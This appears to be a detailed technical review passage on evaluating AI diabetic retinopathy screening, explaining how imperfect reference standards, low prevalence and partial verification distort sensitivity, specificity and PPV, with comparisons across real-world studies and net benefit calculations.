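The studies in earlier sections used four main kinds of reference standard.

| Reference standard | Where researchers used it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One ophthalmologist reading the AI's photographs | Midland, Lodi | One person's mistakes become the truth |
| A screening programme's final human grade | London | Not every photograph gets a second reading |
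| A panel that discusses disagreements | ARDA | The panel sees only what a flat photograph shows |
| A reading centre with wider, stereoscopic photographs, sometimes with OCT | IDx-DR and EyeArt trials | Cost; it finds disease outside the area the AI sees |

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared retina specialists' individual grades with their consensus. Three specialists graded 1,813 photographs separately, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Judged against that consensus for moderate or worse DR, each specialist alone had a specificity of about 99% but a sensitivity of only 74% to 82%. Taking the majority vote of the three raised sensitivity to 88%, which still missed about one in eight of the cases identified by consensus. These figures may overstate the specialists' accuracy because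 they had helped to form the consensus.

Three general ophthalmologists also graded the photographs and had sensitivities of 75% to 76%. Where their majority grade differed from the consensus, the most common reason was a missed microaneurysm (36% of disagreements), followed by artefacts such as dust on the lens (20%). In another 16%, the graders disagreed about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage. That distinction can decide whether an eye is graded as mild or moderate DR, and so whether an AI positive counts as correct.

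When the reference diagnosis misses disease, correct AI positives are counted as false positives. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* describes an example from a Spanish programme in which general practitioners graded the photographs first. An ophthalmologist re-read 328 sets of photographs that the software had flagged for referral but the general practitioners had graded as mild DR, and judged 306 of them (93%) to be referable. The researchers chose photographs in which the general practitioner had already seen some DR, so the share would presumably be lower among all the apparent false positives.

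An eye examination is not necessarily a better reference than photographs. In the study by Lim and colleagues, ophthalmologists examined each eye through a widened pupil, and a reading centre graded wide stereoscopic photographs of the same eyes. The reading centre found mtmDR in 207 eyes. The ophthalmologists identified 57 of these (28%) and called three other eyes positive. Retina specialists detected 59.5% of the eyes with mtmDR that they examined, and general ophthalmologists detected 20.6%. Two clinics accounted for two-thirds of the general ophthalmologists' misses, so the figures may be unusually low. Lim and colleagues attribute the retina specialists' misses mainly to grading moderate DR as mild.

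EyeArt gave 279 positive results among the gradable eyes, and 68% were correct according to the reading centre. If the ophthalmologists' examinations were the reference instead, only 60 eyes would have mtmDR, so at most 22% of the positives could be correct. A clinic that checks AI referrals by examining the patients may therefore find a much lower PPV than the trial did, even if the software works just as well.

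### Reference errors where disease is rare

Small errors in the reference diagnoses can greatly distort measured sensitivity when prevalence is low. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people, 100 have referable disease, and the AI system has a true sensitivity of 90% and a true specificity of 92%. The reference diagnoses identify all 100 cases but have a specificity of 98%, so 198 of the 9,900 people without referable disease are wrongly labelled as having it. If the AI's errors are independent of the reference errors, it will flag 90 of the real cases and about 16 of the 198 mislabelled people. Its measured sensitivity will therefore be 106 out of 298, or about 36%.

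| | Reference positive | Reference negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI positive | 106 | 776 | 882 |
| AI negative | 192 | 8,926 | 9,118 |
| Total | 298 | 9,702 | 10,000 |

The AI appears to have a sensitivity of 106 out of 298, or about 36%. Two-thirds of the people the reference counts as cases are healthy, and whenever the AI correctly clears one of them, the study records a missed case. Specificity is still 92%, and PPV changes only from 10% to 12%. In a study like this, a very low sensitivity could be due more to errors in the reference diagnoses than to errors by the software.

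If researchers know how accurate the reference is, they can try to correct for its errors. One standard formula is:

corrected sensitivity = (*A* × *Sp* − *B*) / [*R* − *N* × (1 − *Sp*)]

Here *A* is the number of AI positives, *B* the number of those that the reference calls negative, *R* the number of reference positives, *N* the number of people and *Sp* the specificity of the reference. In the example, the formula gives a sensitivity of (882 × 0.98 − 776) / (298 − 200), or about 90%, which is the true value. But if the researchers mistakenly assumed a reference specificity of 97.5% instead of 98%, it would give about 175%.

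*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested this correction in simulations. The correction worked well when the errors were independent, but could produce impossible values when prevalence was below 10%, as it usually is in DR screening. At 1% prevalence, improving the reference is likely to be more useful than correcting for its errors afterwards.

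The AI's errors also may not be independent of the human graders' errors when both look at the same photograph, because drusen or sheen can mislead both. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, explains that independent errors tend to make a test look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors can make it look better. In the most extreme version of the example, the AI flags all 198 people whom the reference wrongly labels as diseased, while still flagging 882 people in total. Its apparent sensitivity is then 97% and its apparent PPV is 33%, more than three times the true PPV. A reference based on different evidence, such as OCT, makes shared errors less likely.

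ARDA's results for sight-threatening DR may have this problem. Both the software and the ophthalmologists identified DME from exudates near the centre of the macula. Brant and colleagues acknowledge that this method is poorer than OCT, which the clinics using ARDA do not have. The software and the ophthalmologists could therefore agree about an eye and both be wrong about whether it had DME.

### When only the positives get an examination

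In routine practice, usually only patients with a positive result go on to an eye examination. Statisticians call this partial verification. The service can measure PPV, because it learns which positive results were correct, but it cannot measure sensitivity or specificity directly, because it doesn't know how many people with negative results have disease.

Suppose a service screens 1,000 people and examines all 100 who test positive, 40 of whom have referable disease. The PPV is 40%. If none of the 900 people who test negative has the disease, sensitivity is 100% and specificity is 93.8%. If 40 of them have it, sensitivity falls to 50%, but specificity is still 93.5%. When disease is known to be rare, a service can therefore estimate specificity fairly well from its positives and the total number screened, but it can't estimate sensitivity this way.

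*Performance and Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Portugal* reports that among eyes that hospital doctors examined after a positive screening result, 32.2% had mild DR, 29.7% had pre-proliferative DR and 15.8% had macular disease that needed treatment. Another 17.3% had an eye condition other than DR, most often cataract. These percentages help in judging the referrals, but they don't measure how much disease the screening missed.

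Examining a few of the negatives helps less than one might expect. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe an invented cancer screening programme with 500 patients:

| | Screened | Had a biopsy | Had cancer on biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scan | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Negative scan | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, sensitivity is 50 out of 55 (91%) and specificity is 35 out of 60 (58%). Both figures are misleading because the calculation leaves out most people with negative scans. The usual correction assumes that patients without a biopsy resemble those with a biopsy and the same scan result. This gives about 67 cancers among the 100 people with positive scans and 50 among the 400 with negative scans. Sensitivity falls to 57% and specificity rises to 91%. PPV remains 67% because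 the correction scales up true and false positives equally.

The corrected sensitivity is very unstable because each case found among the negatives stands for ten in the full group, and a good screening test misses few cases. If only one of the 40 biopsies after a negative scan had found cancer, rather than five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87%. Brant and colleagues largely avoided partial verification by sampling photographs regardless of ARDA's result.

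The Lodi study tried to verify everyone, but 33 of its 1,085 examinations lacked a complete ophthalmologist's report, including 15 with a negative AI result. Vassallo and colleagues calculated that sensitivity would fall from 100% to 96% if one of those 15 people had referable DR, and to 62.5% if all 15 did. Under the extreme assumptions they tested for all 33 people, PPV stayed between 8.7% and 14.9%. It is very unlikely that all 15 had referable disease, but two of them had DR whose grade the ophthalmologist had not recorded.

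## Results from routine screening services

Lodi's PPV of 9.2% is among the lowest measured outside pivotal trials, while a diabetes clinic in Zagreb measured 98%. Prevalence explains part of that range. When one system had similar specificity in two groups of patients, its PPV was higher in the group with more disease. But specificity ranged from 14% to nearly 100%, and the studies had different target diseases, so services with higher prevalence did not always have higher PPVs.

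### Live use, parallel runs and stored photographs

Some papers describe results as "real-world" even though no clinic used the software in patient care. In live use, staff take photographs for the software and see its result while caring for the patient. In a parallel run, the software reads current photographs but patients get their usual care. Researchers can also run software on photographs that a service stored years earlier. They can then test several systems on the same set of thousands of images, but nobody can retake a picture that the software rejects.

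The figures for Midland, Lodi and ARDA in southern India come from live use. For ARDA, Brant and colleagues graded samples of the service's photographs afterwards. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Joseph, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested live screening at five Australian sites, including general practices and endocrinology clinics. The software gave an immediate result, and staff referred anyone with referable DR or ungradable photographs. In Denmark, ten general practices used RetinaLyze at routine diabetes appointments. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues, 2026) analysed results for the 183 patients who then had a standard screening at an eye clinic.

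*Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with Automated Retinal Image Analysis* followed 180 patients at an American primary care clinic serving a low-income population. The clinic used EyeArt, and a human grader also read the photographs.

In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues first ran three AI systems in parallel with usual care on 500 eyes of 250 people around Chandigarh, in northern India. They then installed the best-performing system in a community health centre in Moga district, Punjab, where it screened 343 people.

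Heydon, Egan and colleagues (2021) carried out the largest parallel run, in England, and reported it in *Prospective evaluation of an artificial intelligence-enabled algorithm for automated diabetic retinopathy screening*. They ran EyeArt on photographs from 30,405 consecutive screening visits, about 10,000 each from North East London, South East London and Gloucestershire, and kept every photograph, including partial and blurred ones. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the software on 875 inpatients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg, Germany. All but a few of them also had an eye examination through widened pupils. The Zagreb figures come from *Diagnostic Accuracy and Real-Life Advantages of the MONA.health Artificial Intelligence Software*, in which 296 patients were photographed with one camera for human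 graders and another for the software.

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) used stored photographs from 23,724 US veterans screened in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. The London evaluation of eight systems also used stored photographs. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, the IDx-DR results came from live screening in Poznań, Poland, and the researchers later ran RetCAD on the same patients' stored photographs.

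Developers were involved in some of these studies. Google and Verily staff helped to evaluate ARDA, and the Midland team was testing its own system. RetinaLyze and the maker of RetCAD each supplied their software free, and MONA.health lent the Zagreb clinic a camera and a laptop but took no part in the analysis. Heydon and colleagues worked independently of any company. Lee and colleagues invited 23 companies and agreed not to reveal which result belonged to which company, but only five took part.

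### The results side by side

The PPVs below come from published counts where available. "About" marks a figure calculated from other published results. The unit of analysis is a patient or a visit unless otherwise noted in the table.

| System and place | Target disease | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Ungradable photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midland, live | Moderate or worse DR | 1.0% | 100% | 92% | 12% | Every patient had a result |
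| DAIRET, Lodi, live | Moderate or worse DR | 2.4% | 100% | 76% | 9% | Software graded them anyway |
| ARDA, southern India, live | Severe or proliferative DR | 3.7% | 97% | 96% | 51% | Left out |
| EyeArt, England, parallel | English referable DR | 4.9% | 99% | 54% | 10% | Left out if ungradable to humans |
| RetinaLyze, Denmark, live | Any DR (images) | 5.7% | 74% | 90% | 31% | Software graded them anyway |
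| IDx-DR, Karlsburg, parallel | Severe or proliferative DR | About 7% | 94% | 90.5% | About 41% | Left out |
| MONA, Zagreb, parallel | Moderate or worse DR (eyes) | 10.8% | 100% | 99.8% | 98% | Patients with poor views excluded |
| Eight systems, London, stored | English referable DR | 12.5% | 84–99% | 30.5–86.5% | 17–47% | Positive if the software failed |
| AI-3, Moga, live | Referable DR (eyes) | 17% | 79% | 98% | 90% | Left out |
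| IDx-DR, Poznań, live | Moderate or worse DR, or DME | 19% | 99% | 69% | 42% | Left out |
| RetCAD, Poznań, stored | Moderate or worse DR, or DME | 19% | 89% | 95% | 80% | Left out |
| Five Australian sites, live | Referable DR | About 22% | 84% | 96% | About 86% | Referred |
| Seven systems, US veterans, stored | Any DR, or ungradable | 24% | 51–86% | 60–84% | 36–51% | Counted as disease |
| EyeArt, US low-income clinic, live | Referable DR, or ungradable | 26% | 100% | 66% | 50% | Counted as disease |
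| AI-3, Chandigarh, parallel | Any DR (eyes) | 27% | 68% | 96% | 87% | Left out |

PPV tends to rise down the table, but unevenly. ARDA's PPV for severe disease was 51% at a prevalence of 3.7%, about the same as EyeArt's PPV in the American clinic, where prevalence was 26%. ARDA wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of people without its target disease, while EyeArt wrongly flagged 34%.

The Australian row shows how to recover a missing PPV. Overall accuracy depends only on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, so any three of these four figures are enough to work out the other. Joseph and colleagues report an accuracy of 93.3%, a sensitivity of 83.7% and a specificity of 96.1%:

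prevalence = (96.1 − 93.3) / (96.1 − 83.7) = about 22.6%

At that prevalence, the PPV is about 86%. The confidence interval for specificity is too narrow for 863 people, so the results probably count eyes rather than patients. The prevalence among patients may have been somewhat different, but the gap from Midland's 1% is still large. At Midland's prevalence, the newer system's PPV would have been about 18%. Endocrinology clinics tend to see people with more complicated diabetes, which may account for much of the higher prevalence.

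### The same software in groups with more and less disease

Comparisons within a study are a fairer test of whether PPV follows prevalence than comparisons between studies, because studies also differ in software and in how they define disease. Three of these studies report enough detail for a within-study comparison. The English figures exclude visits that human graders could not grade.

| Software | Group | Prevalence | Specificity | PPV |
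|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIRET | Lodi, diabetes for under 10 years | 1.0% | 76% | 4% |
| DAIRET | Lodi, diabetes for 10 years or more | 4.4% | 76% | 16% |
| EyeArt | Gloucestershire | 3.9% | 56% | 8% |
| EyeArt | South East London | 5.3% | 52% | 10% |
| EyeArt | North East London | 5.6% | 54% | 11% |
| IDx-DR | Poznań, read by Polish graders | 8% | 69% | 22% |
| IDx-DR | Poznań, read by Indian graders | 26% | 69% | 53% |

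Specificity barely changed between groups, so the formula predicts PPV well here. Combining the sensitivity and specificity from the Polish graders' group with the other group's prevalence gives a predicted PPV of 54%, and the actual PPV was 53%.

In the Poznań comparison, IDx-DR also flagged more of the Indian graders' patients, 49% compared with 36%. This suggests that the patient groups differed, and that the Indian graders weren't just quicker to diagnose disease.

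In Lodi, only six of the people with a shorter duration of diabetes and 19 of those with a longer duration had referable DR, so both PPVs are imprecise, but their 95% intervals (roughly 1% to 8% and 10% to 24%) do not overlap. Vassallo and colleagues found that specificity varied with age and type of diabetes but hardly at all with duration. A doctor in that clinic who knew how long a patient had had diabetes could therefore judge how likely a positive result was to be correct much better than from the overall PPV of 9.2% alone.

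In North East London, EyeArt's PPV was 11% on the photographs that Heydon and colleagues processed in early 2017, and 26% in the later evaluation of eight systems. Over the same period, the prevalence of referable DR at gradable visits rose from 5.6% to 12.5%. The false-positive rate fell from 46% to 40%, perhaps because the software had changed. The 2017 sensitivity and false-positive rate would have given a PPV of about 23% at the later prevalence, so most of the improvement came from the rise in prevalence.

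### Different software on the same patients

In Poznań, IDx-DR and RetCAD read photographs of the same 758 patients, so prevalence cannot explain the differences between their results. Of these patients, 142 had referable DR. IDx-DR found 141 of them and wrongly flagged 191 other people, while RetCAD found 127 and wrongly flagged 32. Choosing RetCAD would therefore have avoided 159 false positives but missed 14 more cases, or about 11 fewer false positives for each extra missed case. Each system missed only one or two of the 36 people with sight-threatening DR. A service might reasonably prefer RetCAD if it is short of specialist appointments, or IDx-DR if it is worried that patients won't return for their next screening.

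The researchers excluded patients whose photographs either system rejected, so the comparison does not favour either system on image quality. All the photographs had already passed IDx-DR's quality check, so the study could not test how RetCAD would have handled those that IDx-DR rejected.

In the first stage of the Indian study, specificity for any DR ranged from 14% to 96%. The least specific system flagged 446 of the 500 eyes. Human graders found DR in 133, so even if the system caught them all, at most about 30% of its positives could have been correct. Eyes picked at random would have had DR about 27% of the time. The most specific system, AI-3, had a PPV of 87% on the same eyes but missed nearly a third of those with DR. A fourth system, authorised by the FDA, left the study after an interim analysis showed low specificity, so the range might have been wider if it had stayed.

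Lee and colleagues found PPVs of 36% to 51% for the seven systems that read the veterans' photographs. They counted a positive as correct if the original human grader saw any DR, even mild, or found the photographs ungradable. This definition covered 24% of the 34,901 visits, but only 3.7% involved moderate or worse DR. The lowest sensitivity and highest PPV in the paper imply that every system flagged at least about 8,500 visits, so at most about 15% of any system's positives could have involved moderate or worse DR.

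The definition also affects the comparison between the two cities. PPVs ranged from 25% to 39% in Atlanta and from 42% to 63% in Seattle, partly because Seattle had more ungradable images and flagging one counted as a correct result. The share of ungradable visits was 2.5% in Atlanta, where staff routinely widened patients' pupils, and 16.2% in Seattle, where they did not. Lee and colleagues suggest that the difference in PPV reflects the prevalence of DR, which they give as 14.8% in Atlanta and 30.0% in Seattle, but those percentages include ungradable visits. Human graders saw DR at 12.3% of Atlanta visits and 13.7% of Seattle visits.

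A system with a higher PPV can also miss dangerous cases. In a subset of 735 visits that specialists regraded, the most specific of the seven systems had 90% specificity, compared with 84% for the veterans' service's own graders. But it missed about a quarter of the people with proliferative DR, while the human graders missed none whose photographs were gradable.

### Published PPVs that do not match the counts

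Several of these papers report PPVs that do not match their own data. The abstract of the Poznań study gives 48.1% for IDx-DR and 96.4% for RetCAD, but the study's counts give 42.5% and 79.9%. The abstract overstates RetCAD's PPV more, implying that one in 28 positives was wrong when the counts show about one in five.

The Zagreb study reports PPVs of 99.3% for referable DR and 85.9% for DME, but its counts give 98.5% and 68.4%. MONA flagged 65 eyes for DR, 64 of them correctly, and 19 for DME, 13 of them correctly. The reported PPVs are exactly what the PPV formula gives at prevalences of 22% for referable DR and 6% for DME, but 10.8% of the eyes in the study had referable DR and 2.2% had DME. The researchers probably entered the wrong prevalences into a calculator.

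MONA's specificity for diabetic macular edema (DME) was 99% in a study that excluded people with other retinal diseases and people whose retinas could not be seen clearly. Even so, nearly a third of its positive results were false.

In Moga, Duggal and colleagues report that AI-3 had a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7% for any DR. This cannot be right, because the software labelled only 124 eyes as having DR, while human graders found it in 189. The figures make sense if the paper has swapped the labels for disease and no disease. Sensitivity is then about 65%, specificity is 99.6%, and PPV is 98% rather than the printed 87.4%. The figures for referable DR in the results table do fit the counts. AI-3 also found only nine of the 34 eyes with DME, so its high PPVs are an incomplete measure of its safety.

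### Positives checked by an eye examination

Most of the studies above checked the AI against human readings of photographs. Studies from Denmark and Germany checked it against findings from a separate visit or an examination.

The Danish patients were 18 to 70 years old and had type 2 diabetes. Practice staff photographed them without widening their pupils, and an eye clinic rescreened them about six weeks later with drops and a different camera. RetinaLyze detects only red lesions such as haemorrhages, and Krogh and colleagues counted even a "few changes" result as positive. The software flagged 45 of 336 images, and 14 of these came from eyes that had DR in the eye clinic's photographs. The PPV was therefore 31%, with an interval of about 20% to 46%.

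Two specialists judged 18.6% of the practices' images ungradable, but RetinaLyze did not reject any. Excluding the ungradable images changed the PPV only from 31% to 29%, but the danger is that a patient whose retina is barely visible could be given an all-clear. RetinaLyze missed five of the 19 images from eyes with DR, and two of those five were ungradable.

The patients in Karlsburg were in hospital for their diabetes, so they had more severe disease than people in ordinary screening. IDx-DR labelled 83 of them as having severe DR, which in its reports includes proliferative disease. This count and the device's published sensitivity and specificity imply that about 34 of those labels matched the eye examination, a PPV of about 41%. Many of the other patients given this label may have had milder DR and still needed referral.

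Hunfeld and colleagues found that IDx-DR gave a more severe grade than the eye examination in 41% of patients with usable photographs and a milder one in about 5%. Some of the more severe grades could have been correct, because eye examinations can miss disease that shows up in photographs, as Lim and colleagues found. But IDx-DR also graded 44% of patients more severely than the ophthalmologists did when they read the same photographs, so disease missed at the examination is unlikely to be the main explanation.

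The software gave no grade for 37% of the Karlsburg patients. Examiners could not get a full set of images from 10.5%, and IDx-DR rejected the photographs of another 26.1%. The study did not allow pupil-widening drops or retakes after a rejection, so a clinic following the American instructions should expect a lower rate. The Karlsburg rate is still far higher than in the IDx-DR pivotal trial, where the software could not use the photographs of about 4% of participants.

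American primary care reports on live use have mostly measured things other than the AI's accuracy. At OhioHealth, a health system in Columbus, Yun, Schell and colleagues found that 36% of examinations in May 2023 produced photographs that the software could not interpret. The share fell to 22% after the practice began offering drops to patients over 64 and to those who had already had a failed examination. Even at that rate, a clinic that referred every patient with uninterpretable photographs would send more than one in five people to a specialist, in addition to those with positive results. In *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026) studied 3,745 patients at Johns Hopkins, but they measured whether patients went to an eye clinic, not whether the AI had been right.

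The table's 50% PPV for the low-income American clinic counts inconclusive results as positives. EyeArt gave 92 patients a positive or inconclusive result, and human readers agreed that 46 of them had referable disease or ungradable photographs. More than half of the 92 results were inconclusive, so the PPV is a poor guide to how often a clear positive meant disease.

A Canadian cost study has the same gap. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) reports that EyeArt flagged 42 of 189 patients with completed examinations at a clinic in Thunder Bay, Ontario. The researchers did not test its accuracy, but they calculated a cost of C$620 per diagnosed case. Dividing the total cost of C$13,648 per 100 patients by that figure gives 22 cases, which matches the percentage of completed examinations that were positive. The researchers therefore appear to have counted every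 positive as a true case. If only half were true cases, the cost would be about C$1,240 per case.

### What the reviews can and cannot predict

*Test accuracy of artificial intelligence-based grading of fundus images*, a systematic review by Zhelev and colleagues (2023), covers 43 studies of 19 systems. The prevalence of referable DR in these studies ranged from 1%, in Midland, to 47%, in an Italian study that counted eyes rather than patients. A test with 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity would have a PPV of 10% at 1% prevalence and 91% at 47% prevalence.

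Only five of the studies were clearly independent of the developer, and the reviewers judged just 11 to be at low risk of bias in how they selected patients. Some of the variation in specificity reflects the age of the software. All 13 studies of older machine-learning systems reported specificities below 80%, compared with six of 31 studies of deep-learning systems, which use large neural networks. The lowest specificity, 20%, came from an early version of EyeArt.

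PPV varies even between studies of a single product, IDx-DR. The review lists three such studies, two from the Netherlands and one from Spain. Their published figures imply a PPV of about 12% at a prevalence of 2.4% in van der Heijden (2018), 40% at 5.0% in Verbraak (2019) and 19% at 4.1% in Shah (2020). The prevalences in the two Dutch studies were not far apart, but specificity was 84% in van der Heijden and 94% in Verbraak. At a prevalence of 5%, the sensitivities and specificities from these three studies, Poznań and the American pivotal trial would give IDx-DR PPVs ranging from 14% to 40%.

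A pooled specificity averages over such differences. *Diagnostic test accuracy of artificial intelligence in screening for referable diabetic retinopathy*, a meta-analysis of 34 real-world studies, reports a pooled specificity of 92% per patient. Its confidence interval describes the precision of that average, not the range of specificities to expect at another clinic.

An invented example shows the size of the gap. Suppose 34 clinics have specificities centred on 92%, with about two-thirds of them between 81% and 97%. This is less spread than among the deep-learning studies in Zhelev's review. The 95% ranges below assume that the log odds of specificity follow a bell curve, with PPV calculated at 5% prevalence and 90% sensitivity.

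| | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all clinics | 89% to 94% | 30% to 45% |
| One new clinic | 62% to 99% | 11% to 80% |

More studies would narrow the range in the first row but hardly change the one in the second, because clinics really do differ. The new clinic's prevalence is also uncertain, which widens the range further.

Ran, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world prospective validation and economic evaluation of deep learning-based diabetic retinopathy detection*, pooled 47 prospective studies and found that performance for referable DR varied significantly with the region, clinical pathway, use of pupil-dilating drops, image quality control and reference standard, among other factors. Their main summary measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, was 0.959. This area is the probability that a system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen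 person with the disease than to one without it. It does not depend on prevalence or on any particular operating threshold, so nobody can calculate a PPV from it.

### Human graders on the same photographs

Low prevalence also reduces the PPV of human graders, so the software's figures are more informative when compared with theirs. Zhelev and colleagues found seven studies that compared the software with human graders on the same images, and in all seven the software was more sensitive and less specific.

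The loss in PPV ranged from small to very large. In a Thai study with a prevalence of 12%, regional graders had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 98%, while Google's system had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96%. These figures imply PPVs of about 84% for the graders and 75% for the software. Most services would probably accept that loss to find almost another quarter of all cases.

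The Singapore comparison is much less favourable to the software. Graders had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98.5%, compared with 90% and 83.5% for SELENA. At the 3% prevalence listed in the review, the PPV would be about 64% for the graders and 14% for the software. For every 1,000 people screened, SELENA would find one or two more cases than the graders and produce about 146 more false positives. If a human grader then read only the roughly 187 positives, as in Singapore's semi-automated model, the grader could remove most of the false positives without reading the other 813 sets of photographs.

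## What a positive result leads to and what a false one costs

If the Midland practice had acted on every AI result, it would have sent 17 of its 193 patients to an ophthalmologist, 15 of them without referable disease. How much of a burden those 15 visits would be depends on how many of the 193 would have seen an eye specialist anyway.

### The same 15 referrals in two health systems

American guidelines recommend a yearly eye examination for people with diabetes. In Germany, patients are examined every two years, or every year if they have other relevant conditions, according to *Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025). If every Midland patient had followed such advice, the AI would have cut specialist examinations from 193 to 17 without missing either of the two cases.

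But many people skip the examination. Attendance in the United States can be as low as 20%, according to The Ophthalmologist. If none of the Midland patients would otherwise have gone, all 17 visits would be extra, and 15 of them would be for patients without referable DR. Extra visits matter most where appointments are scarce, because a false positive may delay someone else's treatment. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* cites the Wilson and Jungner criteria, a standard checklist for screening programmes, which require facilities for diagnosis and treatment to be in place before screening starts.

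The Midland system flagged 8.8% of patients, so it would reduce specialist visits if more than 8.8% would otherwise have gone, and increase them if fewer would. At 20% attendance, about 39 of the 193 patients would have been examined. If people with and without disease were equally likely to attend, those 39 visits would have found 0.4 cases on average, whereas the AI would have found two cases with 17 visits.

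So the argument about added work applies to a system like Midland's only where very few people get examinations, but it applies more widely to software that flags more people. In the English parallel run, EyeArt flagged about half of all visits, so using it autonomously would save specialist appointments only if more than half of patients would otherwise attend. These calculations assume that everyone with a positive result goes to the eye clinic and everyone with a negative result stays away. They also leave out other conditions, such as glaucoma, that a full examination might find.

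*Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2025) lists costs from an Oslo study. A specialist visit cost $273, including $164 for the examination, $73 for transport and $36 for the patient's time. An AI reading cost $33. At those prices, specialist visits for all 193 Midland patients would cost about $52,700, while AI readings for everyone plus 17 specialist visits would cost about $11,000. If none of the patients would otherwise have seen a specialist, the whole $11,000 is new spending, or $5,500 for each case found.

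### Net benefit

A service can weigh the cases it finds against its false positives by putting both on one scale. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = true positives / N − *w* × false positives / N

Here N is the number of people screened and *w* is the weight on a false positive. The weight is calculated from a threshold probability, the lowest chance of disease at which an examination is worth doing. It equals the threshold divided by one minus the threshold. Someone who would do at most 10 examinations to find one case has a threshold of 10%, so *w* is 0.1/0.9, and each unnecessary examination subtracts one-ninth of the benefit of finding a case.

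In Midland's counts, referring everyone gives two true positives and 191 false positives, referring no one gives none of either, and following the AI gives two true positives and 15 false positives. With a threshold of 5%, *w* is 1/19, and the AI's net benefit is 2/193 − (1/19) × 15/193, or 0.0063. This is equivalent to finding 6.3 cases per 1,000 people screened with no false positives.

| Most examinations worth doing per case found | Threshold | Refer everyone | Refer no one | Follow the AI |
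|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.4 | 0 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 5% | −42 | 0 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 10% | −100 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 20% | −237 | 0 | −9.1 |

*Net benefit per 1,000 people screened*

Referring only the patients the AI flags is better than referring no one if the threshold is below 11.8%, the system's PPV. The same rule holds for any test, because a positive result justifies an examination only if the chance of disease after it exceeds the threshold. Whether a PPV of 12% is high enough therefore depends on the threshold, not on whether it exceeds 50%. Likewise, referring only the patients the AI flags is better than referring everyone if the risk of disease after a negative result is below the threshold.

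A health system that recommends examinations for everyone at 1% prevalence accepts about 97 examinations per case. By that standard, a PPV of 12%, or about eight examinations per case, is high. A planner with few ophthalmologists might accept only five. Under that limit, referring no one would be better than relying on this AI alone, even though both patients with disease would go undetected.

These comparisons are rough because they rest on only two cases. The exact confidence interval for Midland's PPV runs from about 1.5% to 36%, so the threshold at which the AI stops being worthwhile could lie anywhere in that range. The comparison with referring everyone is more reliable. Even if the system had missed one of the two cases, referring everyone would have been better only for someone willing to do more than about 177 examinations to find one case.

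The table also leaves out the work of taking the photographs, although a nurse spent 10 to 15 minutes on each patient. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people one would be willing to test to find one case if the test were perfect, then subtracting the reciprocal of that number from the benefit. If the number were 500, one would subtract 2 per 1,000, enough to eliminate the AI's benefit at the 10% threshold.

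### Adding a human second reader

Kanagasingam and colleagues wanted an ophthalmologist to review AI positives, and the odds formula shows how much that could help. In Midland, the odds of disease after an AI positive were 2 to 15. An ophthalmologist with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18. A positive review would therefore raise the odds to 36 to 15, a PPV of 71%.

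Ten clinics like Midland would produce 170 AI positives.

| | True cases | False positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI positives | 20 | 150 | 12% |
| After a reader whose errors are independent of the AI's | 18 | 7.5 | 71% |
| After a reader who also passes half of the drusen photographs | 18 | 34.5 | 34% |

The reader looks at 170 sets of photographs instead of 1,930 and removes 95% of the false positives, but rejects two of the 20 true cases. At a threshold of 20%, the second reading raises net benefit from −9.1 to 8.4 per 1,000. Someone willing to do more than about 70 examinations to find one more case does better without the reader, because the two lost cases outweigh the 142.5 visits avoided.

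The PPV of 71% is optimistic because it assumes that the reader makes mistakes as rarely on AI positives as on other photographs of people without disease. The AI has already removed most of the easy photographs, and those that remain include drusen, sheen and dirt that can mislead people too. Six of Midland's 15 false positives were drusen. If the reader mistook half of the drusen photographs and 5% of the other false positives for referable DR, the PPV would fall to 34% (last row of the table).

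Software and human graders sometimes misread the same photographs. *Using deep leaning models to detect ophthalmic diseases* compared software, ophthalmologists and non-physician graders on 300 photographs. Two photographs consistently caused false positives in all three groups, and six consistently caused false negatives. The study does not show how much shared errors would reduce the PPV in a clinic.

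A second reader can also discard correct referrals, as in the Spanish programme where general practitioners had graded 306 referable sets of photographs as mild. Having those doctors check the AI's negatives helped little. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* reports that, of 22,962 people screened, the doctors referred 180 whom the software would not have. Graders at the next level found no retinopathy in 150 of the 180 and moderate or severe DR in three. An ophthalmologist then found no sign of DR in the one graded severe.

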